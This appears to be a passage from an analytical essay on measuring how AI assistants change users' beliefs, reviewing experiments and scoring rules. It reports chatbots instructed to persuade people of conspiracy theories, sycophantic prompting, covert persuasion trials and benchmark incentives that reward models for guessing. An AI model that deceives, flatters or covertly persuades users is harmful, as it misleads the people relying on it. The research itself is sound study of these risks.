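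Laputa also keeps each person's chance of investigating fixed, whereas people with an AI assistant may investigate less. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a model by Baumann and colleagues in which people choose between making an effort themselves and using an AI system that becomes less beneficial the more they use it. People in the model can end up worse off than before AI.

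Other recent simulations include a single AI source that learns from the people it informs. Rodrigo (2025), in *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles*, simulated 500 people estimating a number whose true value was 0.8. Their first guesses averaged about 0.5, and an AI "Oracle" reported the community's average opinion at each step. When only 5% of people had access to the truth, the Oracle could bring everyone else to it, provided they all gave the Oracle enough weight. When everyone had some access, relying heavily on the Oracle slowed them down. They first gathered around the average and then moved slowly towards 0.8.

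Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues are less optimistic in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026). In their model, people listen to one another and to an AI source that keeps retraining on their beliefs. If it retrains too quickly, people hear their own opinions back as though they were new information. No range of training weights then improves learning across all the social networks the model allows. Several local or specialised sources do better, because an error in one doesn't spread to the rest.

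Acemoglu and colleagues measure success by how close people come to the average of everyone's initial evidence. An evaluator could in principle use this measure on disputed questions, because it doesn't require knowing the truth. But it differs from V-value, since a community with misleading evidence could meet the standard and still be wrong.

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model a community with feedback loops and moderate mutual trust, and find that it inevitably settles on a false belief.

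Rodrigo's results probably differ from those of Acemoglu and colleagues partly because the two models make different assumptions about evidence. Rodrigo's informed people are drawn towards the truth at every step, while in the other model everyone gets one piece of evidence at the start and none afterwards. Olsson's work with Laputa also suggests that fresh evidence matters. It looked at two equally capable people who do the same mental arithmetic and get different answers. Moving towards each other's view raised V-value only if they kept rechecking their sums. To judge which model is more realistic, an evaluator would need to find out how often an assistant's users still check things for themselves.

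## What have experiments on users' beliefs found?

Several research teams have tested what people believe after using an AI assistant, and in some cases also before. These experiments measure how real people respond, which simulations can't do. None of the teams reports a V-value, but some used scales that convert into one, at least roughly.

### A chatbot against a search engine

The trials closest to Goldman's design come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 1,147 people in Britain researched political topics with either a chatbot or a search engine. Each person researched two topics, picked at random from climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19.

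Participants rated true and false statements before and afterwards, on a 7-point scale from "disagree" to "agree". One true statement was that Britain's ten warmest years on record had all come since 2002, and one false statement was that the prison population had tripled in ten years. Including both kinds matters because a tool that made people more inclined to believe everything, or to doubt everything, would make their ratings more accurate for one kind and less accurate for the other.

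Both groups moved towards the truth. Among chatbot users, the average rating of true statements rose by 0.13 points and that of false statements fell by 0.18. Among search users, the average rating of true statements rose by 0.08 and that of false statements fell by 0.10. These changes are small on a scale with six steps from end to end.

The chatbot did better in the raw figures, but the researchers based their conclusion on a statistical model that also accounts for the topics people did not research, differences between individuals, and how well they followed the instructions. On the model's own scale, which is not the 7-point scale, researching a topic had an effect of 0.26 for both groups. The difference between chatbot and search was 0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13. AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a summary for the public, reports that knowledge rose by almost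 exactly the same amount with either tool.

That is the best single estimate, but the trial does not establish that the two tools are equivalent. Luettgau and colleagues counted effects between −0.05 and 0.05 as practically zero. Equivalence would require the whole interval to fall within that range, but it extends beyond both ends. The interval's upper end is half the size of the effect of doing the research at all. So the chatbot may have been slightly worse than search, just as good, or noticeably better. The trial more firmly supports the modest claim that people who used these chatbots were better informed about the test statements afterwards than before.

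Chatbot users also finished their research sooner. That is a gain in efficiency, which V-value leaves out.

In the trial, the search engine had no AI features and the chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Mistral) did not search the web. Many search engines now put an AI-written summary above their results and many chatbots search the web, so the two probably differ less than they did then.

In a second study, with 1,711 people, the researchers gave GPT-4o special instructions for some users. One version told it to be as sycophantic as possible and listed the user's political opinions. Another told it to persuade the user of a randomly chosen set of views. Users' beliefs still became more accurate.

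The instructions were milder than they sound, so this result is less reassuring than it seems after the simulations in which a flattering chatbot made users certain of falsehoods. The persuasive chatbot was allowed to use only accurate information and logical arguments. The sycophantic one was given the user's views on policy, such as whether prison sentences should be harsher, but not her ratings of the test statements. It could agree with her about sentencing without telling her anything false about crime rates.

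### Turning ratings into V-value

An evaluator can convert a 7-point rating to a scale from 0 to 1 by counting a rating of 1 as 0 and a rating of 7 as 1, which makes each point worth one-sixth. She reverses the scale for false statements, since a person who disagrees with a false statement is right. On this scale, the chatbot users gained about 0.022 on true statements and 0.030 on false ones, or 0.026 on average. The search users gained about 0.013 and 0.017, or 0.015 on average. Both averages give true and false statements equal weight.

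These figures are rough because an agreement rating is not a degree of belief. Someone who chooses 5 out of 7 may mean that the statement is partly true, or true but badly worded, rather than that she is 67% sure of it. For example, one statement that the researchers counted as true described the cost of educating migrants' children as a major drain on public resources. A person could accept every figure behind it and still disagree because she dislikes the word "drain". The steps on the scale may also be unequal, so that moving from 6 to 7 takes more evidence than moving from 4 to 5. The researchers' model avoids this problem by using only the order of the ratings, but V-value also depends on the distances between them.

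An evaluator could avoid most of these difficulties by asking people how confident they are, from 0% to 100%, that a statement is true. Researchers who study conspiracy theories already do this.

### Correcting false beliefs and spreading them

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with an AI chatbot caused a large, lasting drop in people's belief in conspiracy theories. This was encouraging for those who hoped AI would improve public knowledge. But the chatbot argued only against the theories, so it may have succeeded because its position was true or because it could argue well for any position.

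Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,724 Americans, reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25% and 75% likely to be true. The researchers then randomly assigned GPT-4o to argue for or against the theory.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. When it argued against a conspiracy theory, users' belief in the theory fell by 12.1 percentage points on average, and when it argued in favour, belief rose by 13.7. If the theories were false, as most of them presumably were, these changes amount to V-values of about +0.12 and −0.14. The ordinary version of GPT-4o gave similar results. Talking to GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory is therefore too broad a practice to have a useful score,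 because the effect depends on what the person in control has told the model to do. An average over these two instructions would be close to zero.

The averages also don't show how many people changed their minds by a large amount. The chatbot that argued against a theory moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, while the misleading chatbot, which argued for one, moved only 8% that far. The misleading chatbot more often produced small shifts, enough to make people think the theory might be partly true.

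Participants' trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, and it rose more when the chatbot had misled them by promoting the theory. Olsson's simulated listeners gradually identified the liars, but these participants had ten messages at most and little to check the claims against. A second conversation, in which another chatbot corrected the false claims, brought belief in the theory down to about 6 points below where it had started. That is encouraging, although people misled in ordinary life may never get such a correction.

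In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing against a theory still lowered belief by 11.2 points, but arguing for one now raised it by only 4.8. The increase was smaller partly because, in about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote the theory, it did not really do so and often argued against it.

This third experiment also shows how an answer test can miss a difference in beliefs. Another AI model rated the accuracy of the individual claims at 91 out of 100 on average when GPT-4o argued against the theory, and 90 when it argued in favour. A test that scored answers claim by claim would therefore have rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one raised users' V-value by about 0.11 and the other lowered it by about 0.05. Scoring the overall conclusion would have distinguished them.

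Debunking studies usually recruit people who already hold a false belief. *Just the Facts* (2026), which examines how debunking conversations work, kept only participants who described a conspiracy belief and rated it at least 50 out of 100. It excluded 1,828 people who described no such belief. This is a sensible way to study debunking, but the average gain among believers will be larger than the average gain among everyone who might use the same chatbot.

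Everyone in Costello's experiments had a conversation, so the results only compare beliefs before and after it. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the California Institute of Technology, shows why a comparison group can matter. The researchers recruited 5,432 registered American voters just before the 2024 presidential election. Some received AI-written rebuttals of rumours about voter fraud or inaccurate voter rolls, and others received material on unrelated topics such as making a plan to vote. Both groups then read published articles that repeated these rumours, for instance that non-citizens might decide the result in Arizona.

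On a scale from 0 to 10, agreement with the rumours fell by about 0.13 points among people who had read or discussed the rebuttals. It rose by about 0.19 among the others, because they had seen the rumours without this preparation. The effect of the rebuttals was therefore 0.32 points, or about 0.03 in V-value. An evaluator who looked only at the first group would have estimated a V-value effect of about 0.01. When the researchers contacted participants again after the election, about a week or two later, the effect was 0.20 points.

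The rebuttals also reduced agreement with rumours on the topic they had not covered, by 0.48 points. This may be a sign of broader resistance to misinformation, as Linegar and colleagues believe, but the rebuttals could also have made people doubt any report of a problem with an election. Because all the rumours tested were false, the result would look the same either way. Indiscriminate doubt would be a mixed result for a veritist, since some reports of problems are true. Adding a few true reports to the questionnaire, as the British researchers did with their political statements, would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

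The participants received the rebuttals either as an article or from a chatbot, and the article worked about as well. By contrast, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a large British study of political opinions, found conversation 41% more persuasive than a written message with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5. One likely reason for the difference is that the election chatbot followed a script based on the articles, so conversation had less to add. The election study could also have missed a small difference, because it assigned only 624 people to articles, against 4,808 to the chatbot.

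In the British study, methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Opinions have no V-value, but a developer who trained an assistant to be convincing might make its users' factual beliefs less accurate.

People also form beliefs by seeing what others think. Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, had 1,265 people rate political statements on a 5-point scale, look at other participants' responses, and then rate the statements again. In one condition, each person saw responses from three others. In the other, she saw two, plus a message that an AI model had written to suit her probable taste in news sources and style of argument. People who saw the AI message moved 0.35 points towards the truth on average, compared with 0.10 for the rest. (The paper's table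 of these averages has its two labels the wrong way round, but the text and charts make the direction clear.)

Participants then chose whom to follow in the next round. About 70% of those who could follow the AI did so at least once, and they also tended to choose people with more accurate views than the comparison group chose. The AI could therefore improve what they heard later as well as what they believed at the time. A V-value measured right after one message would not include the later effect.

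The table roughly converts the results so far into changes on a scale from 0 to 1, where a positive number is a movement towards the truth.

| Trial | Practice | Change | Change under comparison practice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Researching topics with a chatbot | +0.026 | +0.015 (search engine) | +0.011 |
| Linegar and colleagues | Getting AI-written rebuttals before reading rumours | +0.013 | −0.019 (unrelated material) | +0.032 |
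| Proma and colleagues | Seeing two people's views and an AI message | +0.09 | +0.03 (three people's views) | +0.06 |
| Costello and colleagues, first experiment | Hearing an AI argue against a conspiracy theory | +0.12 | not tested | – |
| Costello and colleagues, first experiment | Hearing an AI argue for a conspiracy theory | −0.14 | not tested | – |

These numbers don't provide a fair ranking of the chatbots because the experiments differed. Costello's participants started out unsure and spent a whole conversation on one claim. Participants in the British trial researched a broad topic and then rated statements that their research might not have covered. In the network study, the researchers told the AI which statements were true, so it only had to be convincing, whereas an ordinary assistant has to find out the truth first.

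### When good answers do not reach the user

In medicine, researchers have tested the same models both with and without users. In an Oxford-led study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written scenarios in which they had fallen ill. Participants had to say what care they needed, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had in mind. The researchers assigned some participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The rest could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

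When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in less than 44.2%. The comparison group chose the right care about as often as these users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies that it named one in nearly half of cases.

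In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information needed for a diagnosis, and only seven of those users mentioned further symptoms later. Across all the conversations, the three models named a relevant condition between 66% and 73% of the time, much less often than when they were given the full scenario.

More was lost between the reply and the user's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct. Users listed only 1.33, and their choices were hardly more accurate than the models' suggestions. Some loss is expected, since a shorter list has fewer chances to include a correct condition. But if users had been good at picking out the best suggestions, their lists should have been clearly more accurate.

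An answer test that used real users' messages instead of complete case descriptions could detect the first problem, but not the second. The models also made mistakes in conversation. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 relevant questions from the medical benchmark MedQA. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it for the same condition scored below 20%. The researchers then replaced the human participants with AI models playing patients. These simulated patients named relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. How well they did on a scenario was unrelated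 to how well real people did on it.

This is strong evidence that answer tests and belief tests can give different results, although it isn't a full measurement of V-value. Nobody recorded what participants believed before they started, though random assignment largely makes up for that. Participants could also name a condition without being confident of it. And they were imagining an illness, whereas someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully or less clearly.

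The models in the trial date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. Better models might ask users the right questions, but the trial gives no reason to assume that higher benchmark scores would be enough, since its models already did very well when given the facts. Getting the facts is a separate skill, and *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) points out that doctors do it by taking a history. In a classic study of outpatients, the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the history agreed with the final one in 66 of 80 cases.

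Results for newer models also depend on how the tester asks the question. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) compares exam-style prompts with messages like those a patient might write, using models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. It finds that the format affects how often the models seem to underestimate an emergency. Evaluators therefore need a realistic format even when testing only a model's answers.

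People did much better with a chatbot when they had a clear question to ask it. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher built a chatbot that answered questions using California's official voter guide. In October 2024 they gave 1,463 Californians either the chatbot or the guide and asked them multiple-choice questions about proposed laws, such as one to raise the minimum wage. On questions that required reading beyond the first pages of the guide, guide users got 75.7% right, and chatbot users scored 13.7 percentage points higher. Chatbot users were also about half as likely to be highly confident of a wrong answer. The chatbot made no difference on basic questions.

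These participants had the quiz question in front of them, so they did not have to work out what to ask, and the chatbot's source contained the answer. This probably explains much of the contrast with the medical trial. But they also had the chatbot open while they answered, so the quiz measured what they could look up more than what they had come to believe. About a week later, 1,169 of them took another quiz without the chatbot or the guide, and there was no detectable difference between the two groups' scores, though both groups may have learned something. This may not matter to someone who can consult the chatbot whenever she needs it, but a V-value based on what people still believe a week later would treat the chatbot and the guide as equal.

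A user may also accept a wrong answer. In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) asked 261 people to search for the answer to a medical question, such as whether melatonin helps with jet lag. One group saw ordinary search results. A second group saw the results below an AI summary that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. A third group saw the wrong summary and also had a chatbot that suggested ways to check sources without giving the answer.

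The chatbot did not significantly increase the share of correct answers. Talking to it seems to have taken time that people could have spent looking at other sources, and some wanted to get to the answer faster. The trial lasted only a few minutes, so it can't show whether such coaching builds a lasting skill at spotting falsehoods.

### Beliefs in everyday use

All these experiments set people a task, but in ordinary life a topic may never come up. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied everyday use, with models including the recent Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers built a general-purpose assistant and paid 3,160 American voters to use it regularly for their own purposes. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some people's assistants to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular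 government payment to everyone, whenever the subject arose naturally.

After eight weeks, those users' attitudes had moved by only 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued with people about the policy moved attitudes by 0.36, about ten times as much. The effect seems to have been small mainly because users' conversations seldom gave the assistant a chance to make its hidden arguments. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the assistant, it never mentioned the policy to 40% of the users.

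Whether to support a basic income is not a question of fact, so neither number can be converted into V-value. The result is still relevant to Costello's experiments, because it suggests that an assistant instructed to promote a conspiracy theory would do less damage in ordinary use than in a conversation about that theory. To score the assistant across all its uses, an evaluator would have to include the conversations in which the theory never came up.

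The same discount does not apply when people ask about a subject themselves. AISI's researchers also surveyed 2,499 British adults around the 2024 general election and estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to look for information relevant to their vote. If someone asks an assistant about immigration, false information in the reply could affect her beliefs at once.

Some field studies on factual topics don't measure users' beliefs. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial that researchers offered to 5,960 American adults through the Google Health App. Participants talked to an ordinary chatbot or to one of two versions designed to prepare them for a doctor's appointment. Those who used the special versions more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask, and clinicians rated their conversations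 as more comprehensive. A veritist would also want to know whether they understood their condition any better, which researchers could easily test by asking a few factual questions before and after the conversation.

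## Does the score reward the right degree of confidence?

V-value rises whenever someone becomes more confident of a truth, even if her reasons don't justify so much confidence. People who use an AI assistant rely on a source that is usually right and sometimes wrong, so a good score should favour practices that lead them to trust it about as much as it deserves. A theorem of Goldman's shows that someone who judges a source's reliability accurately and updates by Bayes' rule can expect to gain V-value. But someone who trusts the source far too much can expect to gain even more, so the theorem doesn't show that V-value favours the right degree of trust.

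### The Goldman–Shaked theorem

Goldman proved the result with the statistician Moshe Shaked in 1991. It concerns a person who has some degree of belief in a statement and updates it by Bayes' rule when she receives evidence. She needs two likelihoods, which are the probability of the evidence if the statement is true and its probability if the statement is false. In Goldman's example, a diagnostic test has one chance of coming out positive in a patient who has the disease and another in a patient who doesn't. If the person's likelihoods match the real ones, her degree of belief in the truth will rise on average. The two likelihoods must differ, because otherwise the evidence carries no information. Her initial degree of belief must also be between 0 and 1, exclusive, because Bayes' rule cannot change it if she is already certain.

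Suppose a woman is undecided about p, so her degree of belief is 0.50. She asks an assistant that says "p" 90% of the time when p is true and 20% of the time when p is false, and she knows these figures. If it says "p", her degree of belief in p rises to

(0.50 × 0.90) / (0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.20) = 0.818

If it says "not p", her degree of belief falls to 0.111. When p is true, she hears "p" nine times out of ten, so her degree of belief in p averages 0.90 × 0.818 + 0.10 × 0.111, or 0.747. When p is false, her average degree of belief in the true answer is also 0.747, so she can expect to gain about 0.25 either way.

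The theorem also covers people who start out confident and wrong. If the woman begins 90% sure of p and p is true, her expected V-value rises from 0.90 to 0.93. If p is false, it rises from 0.10 to 0.38. Goldman called the gain "objectively" expected because she only has to be right about how reliable the assistant is, not about p.

The proof uses Bayes' rule, which multiplies her belief in a true statement by the probability of the reply given the truth, divided by the probability she gave that reply overall. In the first example, she gave "p" a 55% chance and "not p" a 45% chance. Hearing "p" multiplies her belief by 0.90/0.55, or 1.64, and hearing "not p" multiplies it by 0.10/0.45, or 0.22. With the chances she assigned, these multipliers average 1. But when p is true, she hears "p" 90% of the time instead of 55%, so the average multiplier is 1.495, which raises her belief from 0.5 to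 an average of 0.747. Whatever the numbers, favourable replies are more common when the statement is true than she expected.

Goldman applied the theorem to testimony, which makes the theorem a claim about a social practice. He conceded that people can't easily make their likelihoods match the real ones, but replied that few things would count as practices if people had to be sure of carrying them out correctly every time.

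### Why overtrust scores higher

A second user of the same assistant treats it as almost infallible. When it outputs "p", she sets her degree of belief in p to 0.99, and when it outputs "not p", she sets it to 0.01. Her average degree of belief in the truth is 0.892 if p is true and 0.794 if p is false. The mean is 0.843, well above the 0.747 of the user who trusts the assistant exactly as much as she should.

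A little algebra shows why. Suppose the evidence makes it reasonable to believe p to degree c, and a person actually believes it to degree x. Her expected V-value is

c·x + (1 − c)(1 − x) = (1 − c) + (2c − 1)x

If c is above 0.50, then 2c − 1 is positive, so every increase in x raises the expected score. The best value of x is therefore 1. The woman who has just heard "p" is reasonably 81.8% confident. By her own estimate, her expected V-value is 0.70 if she stays at 81.8% and 0.82 if she becomes certain.

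A scoring rule is proper if a person expects the best score from the degree of belief she really has. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism*, which gives this definition, points out that Goldman's rule is improper. Users are unlikely to game the score, since people can't make themselves certain at will, but evaluators who rely on it could rank practices wrongly. Suppose two assistants give the same answers, but one adds fair warnings about its doubts and the other sounds sure of everything. If users believe the second more firmly, it will have the higher V-value as long as the answers are right more than half the time. A developer who wanted to maximise V-value would therefore have a reason to remove all expressions of doubt.

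The best-known proper rule is the Brier score, which penalises a belief by the square of its distance from the truth. Someone who believes a true statement to degree 0.80 gets a penalty of 0.04. Her expected penalty is c(1 − x)² + (1 − c)x², which is smallest when x equals c. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, uses the negative natural logarithm of the degree of belief in the truth as the penalty. The table applies all three rules to the two users.

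| Rule | Before asking | Accurate trust | Overtrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-value (higher is better) | 0.500 | 0.747 | 0.843 |
| Brier penalty (lower is better) | 0.250 | 0.126 | 0.147 |
| Logarithmic penalty (lower is better) | 0.693 | 0.418 | 0.699 |

The accurate user scores best under both proper rules. Under the logarithmic rule, the overtrusting user would have scored slightly better if she had not asked, because the rule heavily penalizes the few occasions when she is almost certain of a falsehood.

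A proper scoring rule also deals better with the fully sycophantic chatbot that Chandra and colleagues simulated. That chatbot's V-value was roughly zero, although it misled half its users. If all the users ended up 99% sure of their view, the average Brier penalty would have nearly doubled, from 0.25 to 0.49.

### What would a veritist lose by switching?

Fallis and Liddell (2002), in *Further results on inquiry and truth possession*, argue that every scientifically acceptable measure of how much truth a person possesses is a proper scoring rule. They also show that Goldman and Shaked's guarantee fails for every proper rule that is bounded, meaning it has a fixed best and worst score, as the Brier score does.

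If p is true, the woman who starts out 90% sure of it has a Brier penalty of 0.010 before she asks the assistant and an average of 0.023 afterwards. She gains a little each time the assistant agrees with her, but the one wrong reply in ten lowers her confidence so much that she loses overall. If p is false, her average penalty falls from 0.81 to 0.41. She thinks p is nine times as likely to be true as false, so she expects her penalty to fall overall, from 0.090 to 0.062. Fallis and Liddell call this kind of gain only "subjectively" expected, because it depends on her own view of how likely p is.

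The subjective guarantee is quite general. In 1967 I. J. Good showed that, under certain conditions, free evidence never lowers the value a person can expect from a decision. Graham Oddie later proved a similar result for accuracy, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. Under a proper scoring rule, someone who updates by Bayes' rule never expects a worse score from learning something than from refusing to learn it.

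That is probably enough for an evaluator running a belief test, because she measures what happened to users and doesn't need to prove in advance that they will gain. The Brier result also seems right for the woman in the example, since someone who is already nearly sure of a truth has little to gain from a source that will mislead her one time in ten.

*Goldman on Probabilistic Inference* (2002) also argues that the original guarantee, of being objectively likely to end up closer to the truth in Goldman's sense, is less valuable than it sounds. For example, the overtrusting user's V-value also rises, although she reasons badly.

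A veritist who insists on the objective guarantee could choose the logarithmic rule, which is proper and still provides that guarantee. If p is true, the expected logarithmic penalty of the woman who is 90% sure falls from 0.105 to 0.086. But the rule's penalties have no upper limit, so a single user who was completely certain of a falsehood would give the whole group an infinite average penalty, and people do tick "100%" on questionnaires. Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2009), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism I*, reject the logarithmic rule for a different reason, which counts equally against V-value. They argue that anyone who tries to minimise the inaccuracy of her beliefs will face dilemmas unless she measures it by a quadratic rule, such as the Brier score.

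Goldman's version is still useful because an evaluator can calculate a group's V-value from its average degree of belief, which may be all that a study publishes. The Brier score requires each person's answer, because two groups with the same average can have very different penalties. The two rules will also often agree. In the invented example about antibiotics and colds, the search engine scores better than the assistant under both. The sensible course is to record every user's confidence, report both scores, and distrust a gain in V-value that comes with a worse Brier score.

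### Is error worse than ignorance?

An evaluator also has to decide how bad a false belief is compared with having no belief. William James treated knowing the truth and avoiding error as separate commandments, and someone could avoid all error by believing nothing.

Fallis (2004), in *Epistemic Value Theory and Information Ethics*, reports that philosophers have not agreed on how to weigh gaining truth against avoiding error. Goldman implicitly weighs them equally, since one error cancels one truth on his three-state scale. Descartes and Hume cared more about avoiding error, while James seems to have cared more about gaining truth.

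Fallis thinks this difference may explain why Mill and Goldman disagreed about regulating speech. Goldman thought it might sometimes be better not to spread claims that people are disposed to believe on poor evidence, such as those in misleading advertisements. Mill pointed out that censors make mistakes and will also suppress truths. Fallis suggests that both were right about the facts, since free access probably produces more true beliefs and restriction fewer false ones. This explanation is a little too simple, because Mill also made a factual claim that free discussion would produce more knowledge in the long run. But two people who agreed on every consequence could still disagree about the policy.

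Isaac Levi held that inquirers value informative answers as well as true ones. "Either Smith will win the election or she won't" is certain to be true but useless, while "Smith will win" answers the question at a greater risk of error. Levi allowed people to weigh informativeness against that risk differently. Fallis says that Levi, Keith Lehrer, Hartry Field and Philip Kitcher all concluded that no single weighting is correct and that practical considerations should determine the weighting in each case. For example, avoiding error is probably more important in medicine than in sport.

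It is plausible that practical stakes set the penalty for error, but this is awkward for a veritist. If they do, nobody can rank two practices on purely intellectual grounds when one produces more true beliefs and the other produces fewer false ones. An evaluator can at least state the weight she gave to error and check whether a different weight would change the ranking.

Changing to the Brier score also changes how heavily errors count relative to truths. An undecided person who becomes certain of a truth reduces her penalty by 0.25, while one who becomes certain of a falsehood increases hers by 0.75. For people who simply believe what they are told, the Brier score therefore counts an error three times as heavily as a truth.

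That is enough to reverse the earlier result, in which a bold assistant (80 answers right and 20 wrong) had a higher V-value than a cautious one (48 right, two wrong and 50 questions unanswered). The cautious assistant does better on the Brier score, with an average penalty of 0.145 against 0.200. The bold assistant had the higher V-value only because users believed every answer completely. If they had believed each assistant only as far as its record justified, to degree 0.80 for the bold one and 0.96 for the cautious one, the cautious assistant would have had the higher V-value too, at +0.21 against +0.18.

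### Assistants that guess

The weight on error determines how sure an assistant should be before it answers. Suppose its users are undecided and believe whatever it tells them. If an error is w times as bad as a truth is good, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above w / (1 + w). This threshold is 50% when the weights are equal, 75% when an error is three times as bad, and 90% when an error is nine times as bad.

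Many tests of AI models set w at zero. In OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued that the usual benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore outscore one that sometimes answers "I don't know", and developers who compete on these tests will produce models that guess. The paper proposed that tests should state a confidence threshold and deduct points for errors accordingly. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer would lose three points, which is the same rule as above.

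The testing firm Artificial Analysis reports how often models guess on its AA-Omniscience test. It takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and calculates the share that the model answered wrongly instead of declining. Two models with the same number of correct answers can therefore have very different guessing rates.

To see how such a gap could affect users, imagine two assistants that each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. On the remaining 40, the first guesses 60% of the time and the second 5%. If undecided users believe every answer, the first gives them 24 false beliefs and the second gives them two. On the three-state scale with equal weights, the first scores +0.18 and the second +0.29. If an error is three times as bad as a truth is good, the first scores −0.06 and the second +0.27. Real models also differ in how many questions they answer correctly, so the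 guessing rate alone isn't enough to rank them. The rate also excludes guesses that turn out to be right.

The version of V-value that uses degrees of belief handles guessing badly when a question has many possible answers. Suppose a user has no idea of a minor composer's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same degree of belief, about 0.003. Her V-value falls from 0.003 to 0 if she comes to believe a wrong date, but rises to 1 if she comes to believe the right one. An assistant with a 2% chance of guessing correctly would therefore raise her expected V-value from 0.003 to 0.02, even though it would leave her with a false belief 98% of the time. This is nearly the same incentive that Kalai and colleagues found in the benchmarks. On the three-state scale, where suspended judgment scores 0.5, the same guess lowers the expected score from 0.5 to 0.02. On yes-or-no questions, both versions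 give an undecided user a score of 0.5.

### Do people trust assistants when they should?

Guesses would do little harm if users could spot them. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested whether they can, using 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each participant spent at least 30 seconds looking at a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half the versions of the answer were wrong. The wrong physics answer, for instance, multiplied force by mass instead of dividing.

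Participants rated correct answers as barely more accurate than wrong ones, with averages of 3.78 and 3.63 on a scale from 1 to 5. They were more sceptical about the medical answers, but that scepticism did not depend on whether the answer was right. If an assistant was accurate often enough, a user like this might still trust it about the right amount overall, but she wouldn't know which answers to doubt.

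Some screenshots included a factuality indicator, such as a list of sources, a "high confidence" label or a figure of 85% or 30%. The type of indicator made little difference. People rated the accuracy of answers labelled high confidence at 3.77 on average, against 3.62 for those labelled low confidence, so the label affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was true. The researchers attached both labels to right and wrong answers alike, so following them could not have made anyone better informed. The experiment shows that people respond weakly to such labels, but it did not test whether labels that tracked a model's real accuracy would help.

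People may also misread the labels. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users and found that some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, while others thought it was the share of the answer that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean the system had already checked the answer for her. Someone who reads "85% confident" that way will probably end up much closer to certainty than 0.85.

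In the experiment, participants' trust changed sharply once the researchers revealed the right answer. Among those who had seen a confidence indicator, trust fell by 1.42 points on average if the chatbot had been wrong and rose by 0.45 if it had been right. After the reveal, the type of indicator no longer affected trust.

People also commonly make the opposite error of trusting a good source too little. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 Americans photographs of 160 people and asked how likely each person was to be over 21. Participants then saw the verdict of an AI image model (not a chatbot), either "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and could revise their estimate. The AI was right 76.3% of the time. If an estimate counts as correct when it falls on the right side of 50%, participants were right 61.8% of the time before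 seeing the verdict and 66.2% afterwards. More than nine in ten would have done better if they had always adopted the AI's verdict.

The researchers paid participants using a proper scoring rule based on squared error. If they had used V-value instead, someone who was 70% sure would have done best to report 100%.

This experiment also comes close to testing the condition in Goldman and Shaked's theorem, because the researchers told about half the participants the real likelihoods. The AI correctly identified 83% of the people over 21 and 70% of those under 21. Participants who knew this revised their estimates in much the same way as those who didn't. Across both groups, people who had put the chance of "over 21" at 10% or less moved from an average of 3% to 32% when the AI's answer was "over". Under Bayes' rule, they would have moved only to about 7%. People who started between 40% and 50%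 moved up by 8 percentage points, when the increase under Bayes' rule would have been about 24.

These comparisons treat the AI's verdict as independent of the participant's own impression, although both came from the same photograph. The right adjustments were therefore probably smaller, which would partly justify participants' small adjustments in the middle of the scale but not their large ones at the end. Giving people an assistant's accuracy figures does not seem to be enough to make them use Bayes' rule.

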